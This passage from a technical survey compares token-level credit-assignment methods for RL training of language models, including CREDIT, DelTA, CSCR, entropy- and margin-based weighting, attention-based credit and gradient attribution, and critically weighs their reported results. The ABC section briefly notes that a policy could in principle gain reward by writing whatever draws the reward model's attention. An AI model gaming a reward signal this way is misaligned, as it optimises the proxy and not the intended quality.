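At $\lambda=0.1$, "swap" goes from half as likely as "the" to about three-quarters as likely. At $\lambda=1$, the nonsense token is as likely as "the", because neither token depends on the problem. CREDIT avoids the most extreme cases by considering only the informed model's most likely tokens, but a strong correction still makes ordinary words that the sentence needs less likely.

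Shen and colleagues found that values of $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.1 worked best on LiveCodeBench and that accuracy fell steadily at higher values. The input-specific part of the signal started at about 0.18 in every run, but dropped to 0.07 during training with $\lambda=0.5$. They describe a feedback loop in which a strong correction weakens the gradient, the policy becomes more generic, and even less input-specific credit remains.

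The main comparison is with SDPO itself, which is CREDIT with $\lambda=0$. The scores are average accuracies in percent, with the half-width of a 95% confidence interval:

| Task | Qwen3-8B: SDPO | Qwen3-8B: CREDIT | OLMo-3-7B: SDPO | OLMo-3-7B: CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 65.6 ± 5.3 | 66.4 ± 5.6 | 66.8 ± 5.8 | 69.2 ± 5.7 |
| Physics | 71.8 ± 7.9 | 71.7 ± 8.0 | 71.4 ± 7.8 | 72.3 ± 8.7 |
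| Biology | 51.8 ± 11.3 | 52.4 ± 11.4 | 42.0 ± 11.7 | 54.1 ± 11.4 |
| Materials science | 72.6 ± 9.1 | 74.2 ± 8.6 | 77.2 ± 7.9 | 77.9 ± 7.5 |
| Tool use | 68.0 ± 10.7 | 70.4 ± 10.2 | 61.5 ± 10.8 | 67.4 ± 10.2 |
| Average | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.2 |

CREDIT scores higher in nine of the ten comparisons, but the intervals overlap in all ten. Overlap alone doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because both were tested on the same questions. A hard set of questions lowers both scores, so comparing the methods question by question would probably give a narrower interval for the difference. But the intervals account only for the choice of test questions, not for variation between training runs. Each score is also the method's best at any point in training.

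More than half of OLMo's average gain comes from biology, and most of the rest comes from tool use. The one-point gain on Qwen3-8B could easily be noise. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 49.8% when the correction used one other problem, and was 49.6%, 50.6% and 49.4% with two, eight and sixteen. These scores show no trend, so a difference of about a point probably means little. Using one other problem added only 1% to the training time, but using sixteen added 64%.

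The contents of the informed context had a larger effect than the correction. Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering raised CREDIT's LiveCodeBench accuracy by 8.8 points. When the informed context included that reasoning but no known solution, accuracy reached 57.1% by step 35, then collapsed to 26.7%. A context with the solution but no reasoning gave the best stable result.

CREDIT also removes part of a valid reward when a word such as "import" raises the chance of success on every problem. Shen and colleagues warn that pairing feedback with an unrelated problem may produce prompts unlike any the model has seen.

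### Down-weighting what good and bad responses share

Uniform credit has its own problem with frequent tokens, even though it uses no log-ratio. Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026), in *DelTA*, trace it to the gradient $v_t$ of each token's log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that token more likely. A GRPO-style update adds these gradients for responses with a positive advantage and subtracts them for the others:

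$$\Delta\theta\ \propto\ M_+\mu_+ - M_-\mu_-.$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the advantage-weighted average gradients of the two sides, and $M_+$ and $M_-$ are the total advantage on each side. A small update makes a token more likely if the token's gradient points in roughly the same direction as $\Delta\theta$.

Good and bad responses to a problem share formatting, names and stock phrases. These shared tokens are numerous and have similar gradients in good and bad responses, so they pull both average gradients in the same direction.

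Suppose gradients have just two components, one for shared phrasing and one for the choice that decides the outcome. A good response has 90 phrasing tokens with gradient (1, 0) and 10 deciding tokens with gradient (0, 1). A bad response is twice as long, with 180 tokens at (1, 0) and 20 at (0, −1). The average gradients are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), which are almost the same. With advantages of +1 and −1, the update is

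$$(90-180,\ 10+20)=(-90,\ 30).$$

The largest effect is to make the shared phrasing less likely, although it had nothing to do with the outcome.

The effect of the shared phrasing would cancel exactly if the two responses were equally long, or if the algorithm averaged over each response before combining them, as GRPO does. Zhang and colleagues start from DAPO, a variant of GRPO that weights every token equally, so longer responses count for more. But in real training the gradients of shared tokens are only similar, so some of their effect remains under either algorithm.

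DelTA gives each token a weight according to which side its gradient resembles. For a token in a good response, the score is

$$\alpha_t=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert v_t-\mu_-\rVert^2-\lVert v_t-\mu_+\rVert^2}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ controls how sharply the score separates the two sides. In a bad response, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ change places. The score is above 0.5 when the token is closer to its own side's average. In the example, a phrasing token is equally far from both averages and scores 0.5. With $\gamma=0.2$, a deciding token scores 0.88.

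DelTA then recomputes both averages using these scores as weights, which moves them further apart, and scores every token again. If $\gamma$ stays the same, the deciding tokens now score 0.96. Finally, it multiplies each token's credit by $0.8+0.4\,\alpha_t$, which is 1.00 for phrasing and 1.19 for the deciding tokens. The update becomes (−90, 36), so in this example DelTA only partly corrects the imbalance.

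A full gradient for every token would take far too much computation, so DelTA uses $(1-p_t)\,h_t$, where $p_t$ is the token's probability and $h_t$ is the model's final internal representation of the preceding text. Since $h_t$ doesn't depend on the token that follows, a right and a wrong word after the same text get identical vectors if the model gave them equal probability. An alternative that also uses the vocabulary vectors of the written token and its main competing tokens did slightly better, averaging 24.3% on four benchmarks compared with 23.3%.

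On seven sets of competition math problems, DelTA raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base to 28.40%. DAPO reached 22.95%, and the best of the other methods 25.14%. With Qwen3-14B-Base, DelTA reached 39.91%, compared with 37.29% for the best alternative. Zhang and colleagues also compared several weightings on four of the seven sets, using the 8B model:

| Weighting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
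| DelTA | 23.3% |
| DelTA without recomputing the averages | 20.0% |
| Uniform (DAPO) | 19.1% |
| Random weights in the same range | 18.3% |
| Closeness to the token's own side only | 17.9% |

Weighting tokens only by closeness to their own side did worse than not weighting them. The tokens closest to the average of the good responses are the most typical of those responses, but many are equally typical of the bad responses. The table also shows that nearly four-fifths of the gain depends on recomputing the averages once.

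In another test, Zhang and colleagues used the weights only to choose which tokens to train on. Training with DAPO on the half of the tokens with the highest weights gave better accuracy than training on all of them. A random half gave about the same accuracy as all of them, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer tokens. Training on the lowest-weighted half quickly collapsed, which suggests that updates from these tokens are harmful on their own, although they may do little harm when combined with updates from the other tokens.

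### Reducing credit for the tokens that shift most

Most informed-context methods treat a large log-ratio as a sign that a token matters to the outcome. He et al. instead interpret a large shift as sensitivity to the prompt, because words such as "So" and "The" mostly shifted in the same direction under both praise and criticism in their experiment. Their method, counterfactual sensitivity credit reallocation (CSCR), gives these tokens less credit.

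CSCR re-scores each response under both prompts and takes the larger of the two shifts, ignoring the sign:

$$s_t=\max\big(|z_t^{+}|,\,|z_t^{-}|\big),$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the token's log-ratios under the praise and the criticism. Tokens with $s_t$ below 0.05 keep a weight of 1. The others get

$$w_t=1-\gamma\big(1-e^{-10\,(s_t-0.05)}\big),\qquad \gamma=0.2.$$

CSCR divides the weights by their average in the response and multiplies them by the verifier's advantage, so the verifier still determines the direction of every update. Before the division, a "The" that shifts by 0.30 has a weight of 0.82, while a digit that shifts by 0.01 keeps its weight of 1. About one token in six crosses the threshold, so the division raises the credit of the other tokens by at most 4%. The method generates no extra text, but it needs two more forward passes per response.

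He and colleagues trained two models for 300 steps and tested them on five sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem. These are the averages over the five sets:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.7% | 69.6% |
| GRPO | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| RLSD | 48.7% | 69.3% |
| RLCSD | 49.5% | 71.5% |
| CSCR | 53.7% | 73.3% |

RLSD did worse than GRPO here, the opposite of what its own developers had reported.

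RLCSD, which Pan and colleagues proposed in 2026, contrasts correct and incorrect responses to isolate the shifts that depend on the task. This seems the more natural approach to a change of style, because the subtraction should cancel much of what the responses have in common. RLCSD outperformed GRPO by less than half a point on average. Few tokens moved in opposite directions under opposite verdicts, so the subtraction may leave little signal.

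The runs in which the log-ratio set the sign collapsed, which fits He and colleagues' interpretation, but another ablation fits it less well. Reducing the credit of sensitive tokens by up to 20% worked best, but increasing it by up to 20% also beat GRPO. If the extra credit on sensitive tokens were only noise, increasing it should have made training worse. Larger increases, of up to 50% or 100%, tripled or quadrupled the policy's entropy and improved accuracy little. Runs collapsed after reductions of the same size, and their responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to about 6,000 and 2,000.

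Taking the larger shift also reduces the credit of some informative tokens. Suppose a wrong number becomes much less likely when the prompt is positive about the solution and much more likely when it is negative. An informative token should behave this way, but CSCR reduces its credit as much as that of "The". Such tokens are rare in He and colleagues' data, so the error probably has little effect. A score based on only the shared part of the two shifts would avoid the error.

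SC-GRPO and MRTPO give more weight to positions where the added context changes the predictions most, which is the reverse of what CSCR does, and they also beat their baselines. The difference may come from the contexts. SC-GRPO adds a correct solution and MRTPO isolates the information from one verifier, whereas CSCR's prompts contain a verdict and many adjectives but nothing that identifies the wrong step. A large shift after such a verdict can therefore hardly show which step was wrong. Developers can reverse the verdict, as in the third check, and see how many of the shifts reverse with it before deciding whether a large shift should raise or lower a token's credit.

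### Giving more credit where the model was unsure

Other remedies need no added context. They use only the policy's uncertainty at each position, and give near-certain tokens less influence. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Shenzhi Wang and colleagues (2025) updated the policy using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

Later comparisons by other groups gave mixed results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this filter raised DAPO's average from 22.95% to 24.80% on the 8B model and from 35.09% to 36.77% on the 14B model. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, found a smaller gain over DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (47.9% against 47.2%) and a lower score than DAPO on a 1.5B model (53.7% against 55.1%).

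The same paper gives a theoretical reason to use entropy. For the next token $Y_t$ and the final reward $R$,

$$I(Y_t;R\mid s_t)\ \le\ H(Y_t\mid s_t).$$

The left side is the mutual information between the token and the reward, which equals the ideal log-ratio averaged over tokens and outcomes. The right side is the policy's entropy at that position. If the policy almost always writes the same token there, knowing the outcome can't change its prediction much on average.

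This makes entropy an upper limit on credit rather than an estimate of it. In the earlier example with three possible next tokens, the entropy is 1.04 and the mutual information is only 0.10. If all three tokens had left the chance of success at 0.40, the entropy would still be 1.04, but the mutual information would be zero. The same can happen with "The" at the start of a sentence, where many other tokens are possible but the choice doesn't affect the outcome.

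The limit also applies only to averages. Suppose a policy writes the correct digit 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time writes a wrong digit that makes the whole answer fail. The entropy at that position is only 0.06 nats, yet the wrong digit fully explains the failure when it appears. A filter that skips low-entropy positions would miss that error.

#### Uncertain tokens in good and bad responses

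Entropy has no sign, so Yuhang He and colleagues studied successful and failed responses separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B four times, each time updating the model on only the high-entropy or only the low-entropy tokens from either successful or failed responses.

In successful responses, training on low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME as training on high-entropy ones. The model's responses also became less varied, and with 256 attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. In failed responses, training on high-entropy tokens was about 1.5 times as fast as training on low-entropy ones.

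Their method, hindsight-aware policy optimization (HAPO), turns this into a small adjustment:

$$\hat A_t=A+0.2\,\operatorname{sign}(A)\cdot\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{H_t-\bar H}{\sigma_H},\,-\frac{|A|}{2},\,\frac{|A|}{2}\right),$$

where $\bar H$ and $\sigma_H$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy in the group of responses. Tokens with above-average entropy get more reward in good responses and more blame in bad ones. The clipping limits the change to 10% of the advantage.

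With the adjustment, the 7B model averaged 48.6% on six math benchmarks, compared with 43.8% with GRPO. The 1.5B model averaged 57.0%, compared with 53.9%. The closest competing methods, which also use entropy, reached 47.9% on the 7B model and 56.5% on the 1.5B model. Turning off the adjustment for any one of the four kinds of token lowered the 7B average by 0.5 to 1.4 points, and the losses were largest for the two high-entropy kinds. A gain of almost five points over GRPO is surprisingly large for an adjustment that changes no token's credit by more than 10%, and it needs independent replication.

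#### The margin between the two leading tokens

Entropy can also be high when one token is strongly favored. Suppose the leading token has probability 0.90 and a hundred others have 0.001 each. The entropy is 0.79, slightly more than the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the difference between the two highest probabilities, $M_t=p_1-p_2$. This difference is 0.90 when the leading token has probability 0.90 and 0 for the even choice.

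Their method, margin-credit policy optimization (MCPO), converts the margin into a score and then a weight:

$$h_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{0.9-M_t}{0.6},\,0,\,1\right),\qquad w_t=4^{\operatorname{sign}(A)\,h_t}.$$

The method divides each token's weight by the average weight in the response, then multiplies the result by the advantage. In the paper's example, a response has three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20. If the response is good, the tokens get 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times the advantage. If it is bad, the order reverses, and the most confident token, with a margin of 0.98, gets the largest penalty. The training software already computes the probabilities, so the method needs no extra forward passes.

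Chi Liu and colleagues trained MiniCPM5-2B-Base with low-rank adapters on five random samples of training problems. MCPO beat GRPO on all five, by 3.1 to 9.5 points. The mean gain was 6.55 points, from 29.40% to 35.95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 9.0. On Qwen3-4B-Base, MCPO gained 4.75 points over three samples, but the difference was not statistically significant in a *t*-test.

This result is stronger evidence of a real difference than most of those above because it was repeated five times, but the cause is unclear. The MiniCPM model's answers averaged 1,208 tokens with GRPO and 3,275 with MCPO. Across the ten MiniCPM runs, the correlation between accuracy and answer length was 0.87. The two largest gains came on the samples where GRPO's answers were shortest, at 652 and 831 tokens. MCPO may therefore have helped mainly by keeping answers from becoming too short.

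Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare MCPO with random weights, an entropy score, or a GRPO model that writes equally long answers. They suggest that uniform penalties discourage the uncertain words that open new lines of reasoning, and that MCPO protects those words.

In a failed response, HAPO penalizes uncertain tokens more than confident ones, while MCPO penalizes them as little as a quarter as much. Both methods outperform GRPO, so at least one method's gain must come from something other than penalizing the right tokens.

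### Implausible tokens in correct answers

Several of these remedies favor unusual tokens, which can also be a mistake. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* describes how GRPO can reinforce a token that was wrong in context if the response still reached the correct answer. The model may have recovered from the error, or the error may not have affected the answer.

Suppose the policy writes an implausible token once in a thousand times at some position, and the token lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.50. Uniform credit would discourage the token over enough samples, but the policy may write it only once in a long stretch of training, and the response will still succeed half the time. If it succeeds and receives the +0.58 credit from the SQL example, the push on the token's raw score is 0.58, compared with 0.006 for a token with probability 0.99 in the same response. A single success can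 therefore promote an implausible token more than it reinforces any routine token around it.

The corrections can make this worse. With $\lambda=0.1$, CREDIT adds 0.46 to the credit of a token with probability 0.01 under another problem and 0.92 to one with probability 0.0001, whether the token fits or is nonsense. HAPO and MCPO weight positions instead of words, so in a correct response any token at an uncertain position gets extra credit, even one to which the policy gave a very low probability.

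The distinction that matters is between an uncertain position and a token that is implausible even for that position. One simple measure is the token's surprisal minus the position's entropy:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-H_t.$$

If a dozen words are equally likely, the surprisal of each and the entropy are both 2.5, so the difference is zero. A token with probability 0.0005 has a surprisal of 7.6, so at a position with an entropy of 1.5 the difference is 6.1.

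*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* applies the same principle in a method called tail-aware credit calibration (TACO). TACO compares each token's rarity with the rarity expected under the policy at that position, and reduces the credit for unusually rare tokens in successful responses. It never reduces the credit to zero, because a rare token may also be the start of a better method. TACO improved on GRPO-style baselines across four models and eight benchmarks, and made long training runs more stable. A rare token isn't necessarily wrong, so a developer should check some of the down-weighted tokens by hand, especially on hard problems, where the correct step may be one the policy rarely generates.

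### Choosing and combining the steps

CREDIT changes the credit itself and is meant for training without a verifier's advantage. DelTA, CSCR, HAPO, MCPO and TACO start from that advantage and multiply or adjust it, so in principle developers can combine them. But the steps can work against each other. For example, CSCR might give a "So" that opens a sentence 0.8 times the usual credit because it is sensitive to the prompt, while MCPO might give it 1.7 times because other words would have fitted. It is safer to add one step at a time and compare each with a run that shuffles that step's weights. If several steps remain, dividing the combined weights by their average once at the end keeps each response's total credit unchanged.

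The table also includes two remedies from earlier methods, RLSD's use of the verifier's sign and SC-GRPO's minimum in the denominator:

| Fault | How it shows up | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens earn the same credit on any problem | Credit survives a change of prompt | CREDIT: subtract a tenth of the informed log-probability under another problem | A stronger correction also removes problem-specific credit |
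| Good and bad responses share the credited tokens | Credited words are equally common in both | DelTA: weight tokens by which side they resemble | The approximate gradients barely depend on the word written |
| Added text changes the style whatever the verdict | Shifts keep their direction when the verdict reverses | CSCR: reduce credit for sensitive tokens by up to 20% | Training collapses with reductions of up to 50% |
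| Near-certain tokens collect much of the credit | Large total, tiny mean | HAPO or MCPO: give uncertain positions more weight | More credit for stylistic words; longer answers with MCPO |
| The log-ratio rewards mistakes | Planted errors get positive credit | RLSD: take the sign from the verifier | Correct tokens in failed responses still get a penalty |
| Normalization enlarges noise | Large weights where the raw log-ratios are tiny | SC-GRPO: set a minimum for the denominator | A minimum below the noise level has no effect |
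| Correct answers reinforce implausible tokens | High credit on tokens far rarer than their position would suggest | TACO: reduce their positive credit without removing it | Slower learning of useful but rare steps |

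## Attention weights as token credit

Most credit signals start from token probabilities, but several methods instead divide credit using attention weights, which the model also computes in a forward pass. For each token, each layer of a language model takes a weighted average of the vectors of that token and the tokens before it, and the attention weights are the weights in that average. Each layer has several heads that compute such averages in parallel, and in each head a token's weights are positive and add up to 1.

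### Dividing the reward model's score

Attention Based Credit (ABC), from February 2024, applies this to ordinary training with a reward model. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that a reward model computes its score from its representation of the last token. The attention weights at that position therefore indicate which tokens the model drew on. ABC takes these weights from the last layer, averages them over the heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. If $a_t$ is the resulting weight and $R$ the reward model's score, the reward at token $t$ is

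$$\hat r_t = b\,a_t R + (1-b)\,R\cdot\mathbb{1}[t=T],$$

where $b$ sets how much of the score ABC spreads out and the last term leaves the rest at the final token.

Suppose the reward model gives the faulty SQL query a score of −2 and "telefone" receives 40% of the attention. With $b=1$, "telefone" gets −0.8 and the seven correct tokens share −1.2. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that every token's credit has the same sign as the score.

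"Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" also argues that ABC can't change which policy is best. Its proof treats the added rewards as potential-based shaping, where the potential is the score times the total attention on the tokens written so far. The difference between consecutive potentials is then $a_tR$, the reward ABC adds for token $t$. But a potential has to depend only on the current state, and both the score and the attention weights depend on tokens that the policy has not written yet.

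Part of the claim follows more simply from the weights adding up to 1. Every finished response keeps its total reward of $R$, so the best responses remain the best. But PPO evaluates a token by the rewards from that token onward. Suppose the last token could be X, which brings the score to 1.0 and gets 10% of the attention, or Y, which brings it to 0.9 and gets 50%. With $b=1$, the reward at that token is 0.10 for X and 0.45 for Y, so PPO would favor the worse response. With $b=0.5$, the rewards are 0.55 and 0.68, so Y still gets more. In principle, a policy could gain by writing whatever attracts the reward model's attention. Chan and colleagues saw no more overfitting to the reward model than with standard training, though they say they did not explore this fully.

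Their experiments used models that are now several generations old. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task and policy | Reward at the end | Reward spread evenly | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

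The clearest support for using attention comes from the film reviews. ABC needed fewer than half the steps to reach the best reward of standard training, while spreading the reward evenly didn't help. Using the policy's own attention instead of the reward model's gave about the same results as standard training. On dialogue, spreading the reward evenly accounts for 86% of ABC's gain. An automatic judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those from standard training 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues don't report a similar comparison between ABC and spreading the reward evenly.

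*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) applies the idea to DPO. The method shows the reference model both responses in a pair and asks for a one-word answer about which is better. It then multiplies each response token's log-ratio in DPO's loss by the attention from that answer to the token. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.0% with DPO to 60.8%, but the win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 54.0% to 52.1%.

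The tokens with the highest average weights included "Yes", "No", "False" and the first part of "doesn't", which a judge could plausibly rely on. But the weights in each response add up to 1, so words that make up very short answers automatically rank high.

### Following attention to the answer

Direct attention weights miss indirect influence. An early number may affect an equation in the middle of a solution, and the equation may affect the answer, even if the answer hardly attends to the number. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, June 2026) presents FlowTracer, a method that traces such indirect routes using the policy's own attention.

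After the policy has written its responses, FlowTracer runs one more forward pass and averages the attention over all heads in the middle third of the layers. This gives a single number $W_{ik}$ for how strongly each later token $k$ attends to each earlier token $i$. Because the averaging comes first, the method traces routes between tokens but not the layers along the way. Working backward from the answer, it then computes how much of each token's influence gets there:

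$$h(i)=\sum_{k>i}W_{ik}\,h(k),\qquad h=1\ \text{for answer tokens}.$$

Next, it replaces each weight with $W'_{ik}=W_{ik}\,h(k)/h(i)$. The weights leaving a token now add up to 1, and routes that never reach the answer get zero weight. Finally, it spreads one unit of flow over the question's tokens and passes it forward, so the flow through token $k$ is $f(k)=\sum_{i<k}f(i)\,W'_{ik}$.

In a sequence of a question Q, a filler word F, a variable X and an answer A, in that order, F attends to Q with weight 0.6, and X attends to Q with 0.5 and to F with 0.1. A attends to X with 0.7 and to Q and F with 0.1 each. Then $h$ is 0.7 for X, 0.17 for F and 0.55 for Q. The forward pass sends 71% of the flow through X and 18% through F, although F attends to Q more strongly than X does.

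FlowTracer multiplies the GRPO advantage by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the most flow and leaves the others unchanged. Dong and colleagues compared this with giving the same extra credit to tokens chosen in other ways. These are average accuracies on five math benchmarks, for responses of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens:

| Tokens with extra credit | Qwen3-4B, 1K | Qwen3-4B, 8K | Qwen3-8B, 1K | Qwen3-8B, 8K |
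|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.1% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 50.3% |
| Random | 37.2% | 44.7% | 39.6% | 50.9% |
| High entropy | 37.3% | 44.5% | 40.5% | 49.2% |
| High attention, without tracing | 38.6% | 47.2% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| High flow | 39.4% | 48.6% | 43.4% | 52.5% |

The comparison with random tokens suggests that the choice of tokens to receive extra credit matters. FlowTracer also raised accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, from 52.6% to 63.2%. It lengthened each training step by 2% to 5%.

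Some entries in the results are probably copying errors, because those for another baseline on the 4B model repeat the random row at 1K and the high-entropy row at 8K. The gains are also sensitive to the settings. On the 8B model, choosing 20% or 60% of the tokens instead of 40% lowered the average from 43.4% to about 40%. On the 4B model, a multiplier of 2 instead of 1.5 gave 33.3%, well below plain GRPO. Dong and colleagues compared these settings on the same five benchmarks as the main results, which tends to make the chosen settings look better than they are.

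A competing group has also tested FlowTracer. Its paper, *AttnSR* (2026), traces attention between an agent's steps and reports that an adapted FlowTracer succeeded on 95.6% of ALFWorld's household tasks, compared with 91.2% for PPO and 97.1% for the group's own method. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Attention sinks

Attention also has a problem with frequent tokens. Models give very large weights to certain tokens, called *attention sinks*, regardless of their meaning. The usual sink is the first token of the text, which is often a marker that only signals the start. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a model trained without such a marker still develops a sink at the first position, though a somewhat weaker one.

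Part of the cause seems to be that a head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found sinks even in small models, but not in models of up to a billion parameters that used a form of attention without this constraint. It also found that sinks mostly store surplus attention and may add nothing to the head's weighted average of vectors. A large weight on a vector near zero has almost no effect on that average, but credit based on the weight alone would still be large.

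Sinks also occur later in the text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks*, ran Llama2-7B-chat on 100 samples from each of 18 datasets and counted every case in which a token drew more than five times the average attention. The start marker made up 48.2% of the 3.4 million cases, full stops 28.5% and line breaks 18.9%. Full stops and line breaks together made up 92% of the cases other than the start marker. Common tokens have an advantage in these counts, but "the" is not among the nine tokens they list, so being frequent is evidently not enough to make a token a sink.

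ABC only partly solves this problem. It discards the attention on the prompt, including any start marker, but a full stop in the response can still take a large share. The response's first token can also be a sink, even after a long prompt. Huang and colleagues found that this token drew 8.3% of a response's attention in one model and 12.6% in another, roughly 30 times an even share. They reset its share to the average, which is sensible but made little difference. Without the reset, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was slightly higher (61.1%) and the other scores were slightly lower.

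FlowTracer has no specific guard against sinks either, and it uses the middle layers, where Yu and colleagues often found them. Removing routes that don't reach the answer doesn't help if many later tokens attend to a full stop, because some of those tokens lead to the answer. The fixed multiplier does limit the damage. When Dong and colleagues weighted tokens by the amount of flow instead, a few tokens dominated and accuracy fell to 28.7%.

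Dong and colleagues find that high-flow tokens are typically punctuation, line breaks and recurring symbols, which they interpret as places where the model gathers information before moving on. Giving extra credit only to high-flow delimiters gave 38.8% on the 4B model, about three-quarters of the full gain, while giving it only to high-flow content words gave 37.6%. They did not run a control with extra credit for randomly chosen delimiters. Without it, we can't tell whether the flow calculation identified important delimiters or whether emphasizing any delimiters would have helped.

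Their best evidence that high-flow tokens matter is a masking test on grade-school math problems. They cut a solution short, hid 20% of the earlier tokens from the model and had it continue. Hiding high-flow tokens changed the answer 45.9% of the time, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for low-flow ones. The model clearly used those positions. But attention heads that lose a sink have to put its weight on other tokens, which could disrupt the model even if the sink held no information. In one published example, hiding high-flow tokens made the model ramble and lose track of numbers it had already calculated, which fits either explanation.

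### Does attention explain a prediction?

Researchers argued about a more general version of this question in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace trained recurrent networks with one attention layer on tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering. The attention on each word usually agreed only weakly with two other measures of its importance, one based on gradients and the other on how much the prediction changed without the word. Shuffling a trained network's attention weights often changed the prediction very little, and a search could usually find very different weights that led to almost the same prediction.

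Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so it might never produce the weights that someone substitutes afterward. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. On some of the datasets, a network with uniform attention did nearly as well as one with learned attention, so those datasets couldn't test whether attention explains predictions. They then trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention. When they gave the weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context, the original weights were more useful than the alternative ones.

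Wiegreffe and Pinter's result supports using attention as a rough guide to token credit, because learned weights can contain information about which words matter for a task. Jain and Wallace's result is a reason not to rely on the exact shares. If two sets of weights produce the same score, ABC would divide that score among the tokens in two different ways, and we couldn't tell from the score which division is right. Similarly, preference labels don't uniquely determine DPO's token rewards.

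Neither side tested attention as a training signal, and modern language models add a difficulty that was largely absent from the networks they studied. After many layers, the vector at a full stop may summarize the whole preceding sentence. A large attention weight on the full stop could then mean that the sentence mattered, but ABC and FlowTracer would credit the full stop.

### What attention leaves out

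A log-ratio can be positive at one token and negative at the next, but the sign of attention-based credit has to come from another source. ABC takes it from the reward model, FlowTracer from GRPO's advantage, and *AttnSR* from whether the outcome was above the recent average. In all three methods, the tokens or intermediate steps that share an outcome get credit of the same sign. *AttnSR* explicitly treats attention as a measure of a step's relevance, not of whether the step helped.

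Attention also gives a positive weight to a filler word that doesn't change the chance of success, whereas the word's log-ratio is zero if the success probabilities are exact. Because the weights add up to 1, each token's weight also depends on the rest of the response. If the policy adds a sentence at the end, every earlier token's weight can shrink. The earlier log-ratios stay the same, because a token's log-ratio depends only on the text up to and including that token.

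The most important difference is that log-ratios, unlike attention weights, are available for tokens the policy did not write. At the position of "telefone", two forward passes give a log-ratio for every token in the vocabulary, including "phone". Attention weights exist only for text that is already there. A developer could substitute "phone" and run the scorer again, but the new weights would show how much the scorer drew on "phone", not whether "phone" led to a better result. The change in the score would be more informative. Removal methods such as Shapley values, which researchers have tested against attention, use such changes.

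Attention is therefore safer as a multiplier on a verifier's advantage than as a reward by itself. This use needs a stricter version of the shuffling control that moves weights only between tokens of the same type, such as from one full stop to another. If accuracy doesn't fall, the method was probably just giving more credit to punctuation.

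## Gradient, prefix and removal methods compared with the log-ratio

Three other kinds of credit use changes in the reward model's score instead of attention weights. Gradient credit estimates how the score would respond to a small change at one token. Prefix credit is the change in the score as each token is added to the response. Removal credit is the change in the score when a word or phrase is removed, averaged over many versions of the response with other parts removed too.

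### Gradient credit

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a simple test. They replace one token with a meaningless placeholder and measure how far the reward model's score falls:

$$I_i = R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}).$$

Here $E$ is the list of the response's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the reward model, and $\varnothing$ marks the placeholder. For a 1,000-token response, this takes 1,000 extra forward passes. Their method, P2T (process-to-token), estimates all the changes at once:

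$$I_i\approx \nabla_{e_i}R(E)^\top(e_i-e_\varnothing).$$

The gradient is the slope of the score at the token's embedding $e_i$. Multiplying it by the step from the placeholder's embedding to $e_i$ gives the predicted change in the score. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every token.

P2T applies this to a process reward model's score $R_s$ for each reasoning step. A token in that step receives

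$$r_i=R_s\left(1+0.5\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j|I_j|}\right),$$

where the sum runs over the step's tokens. P2T then adds $r_i$ to the GRPO advantage. In a 50-token step, the average token gets 1.01 times the step's score, and a token with a fifth of the total influence gets 1.10 times.

On seven math benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% after GRPO, 50.6% when every token also got its step's score, and 53.8% with P2T. More than half of P2T's gain over GRPO therefore came from an adjustment that adds about 1% to a 50-token step's total credit. This effect is surprisingly large, and the ablations don't include a run with shuffled weights to confirm that it depends on which tokens receive the credit.

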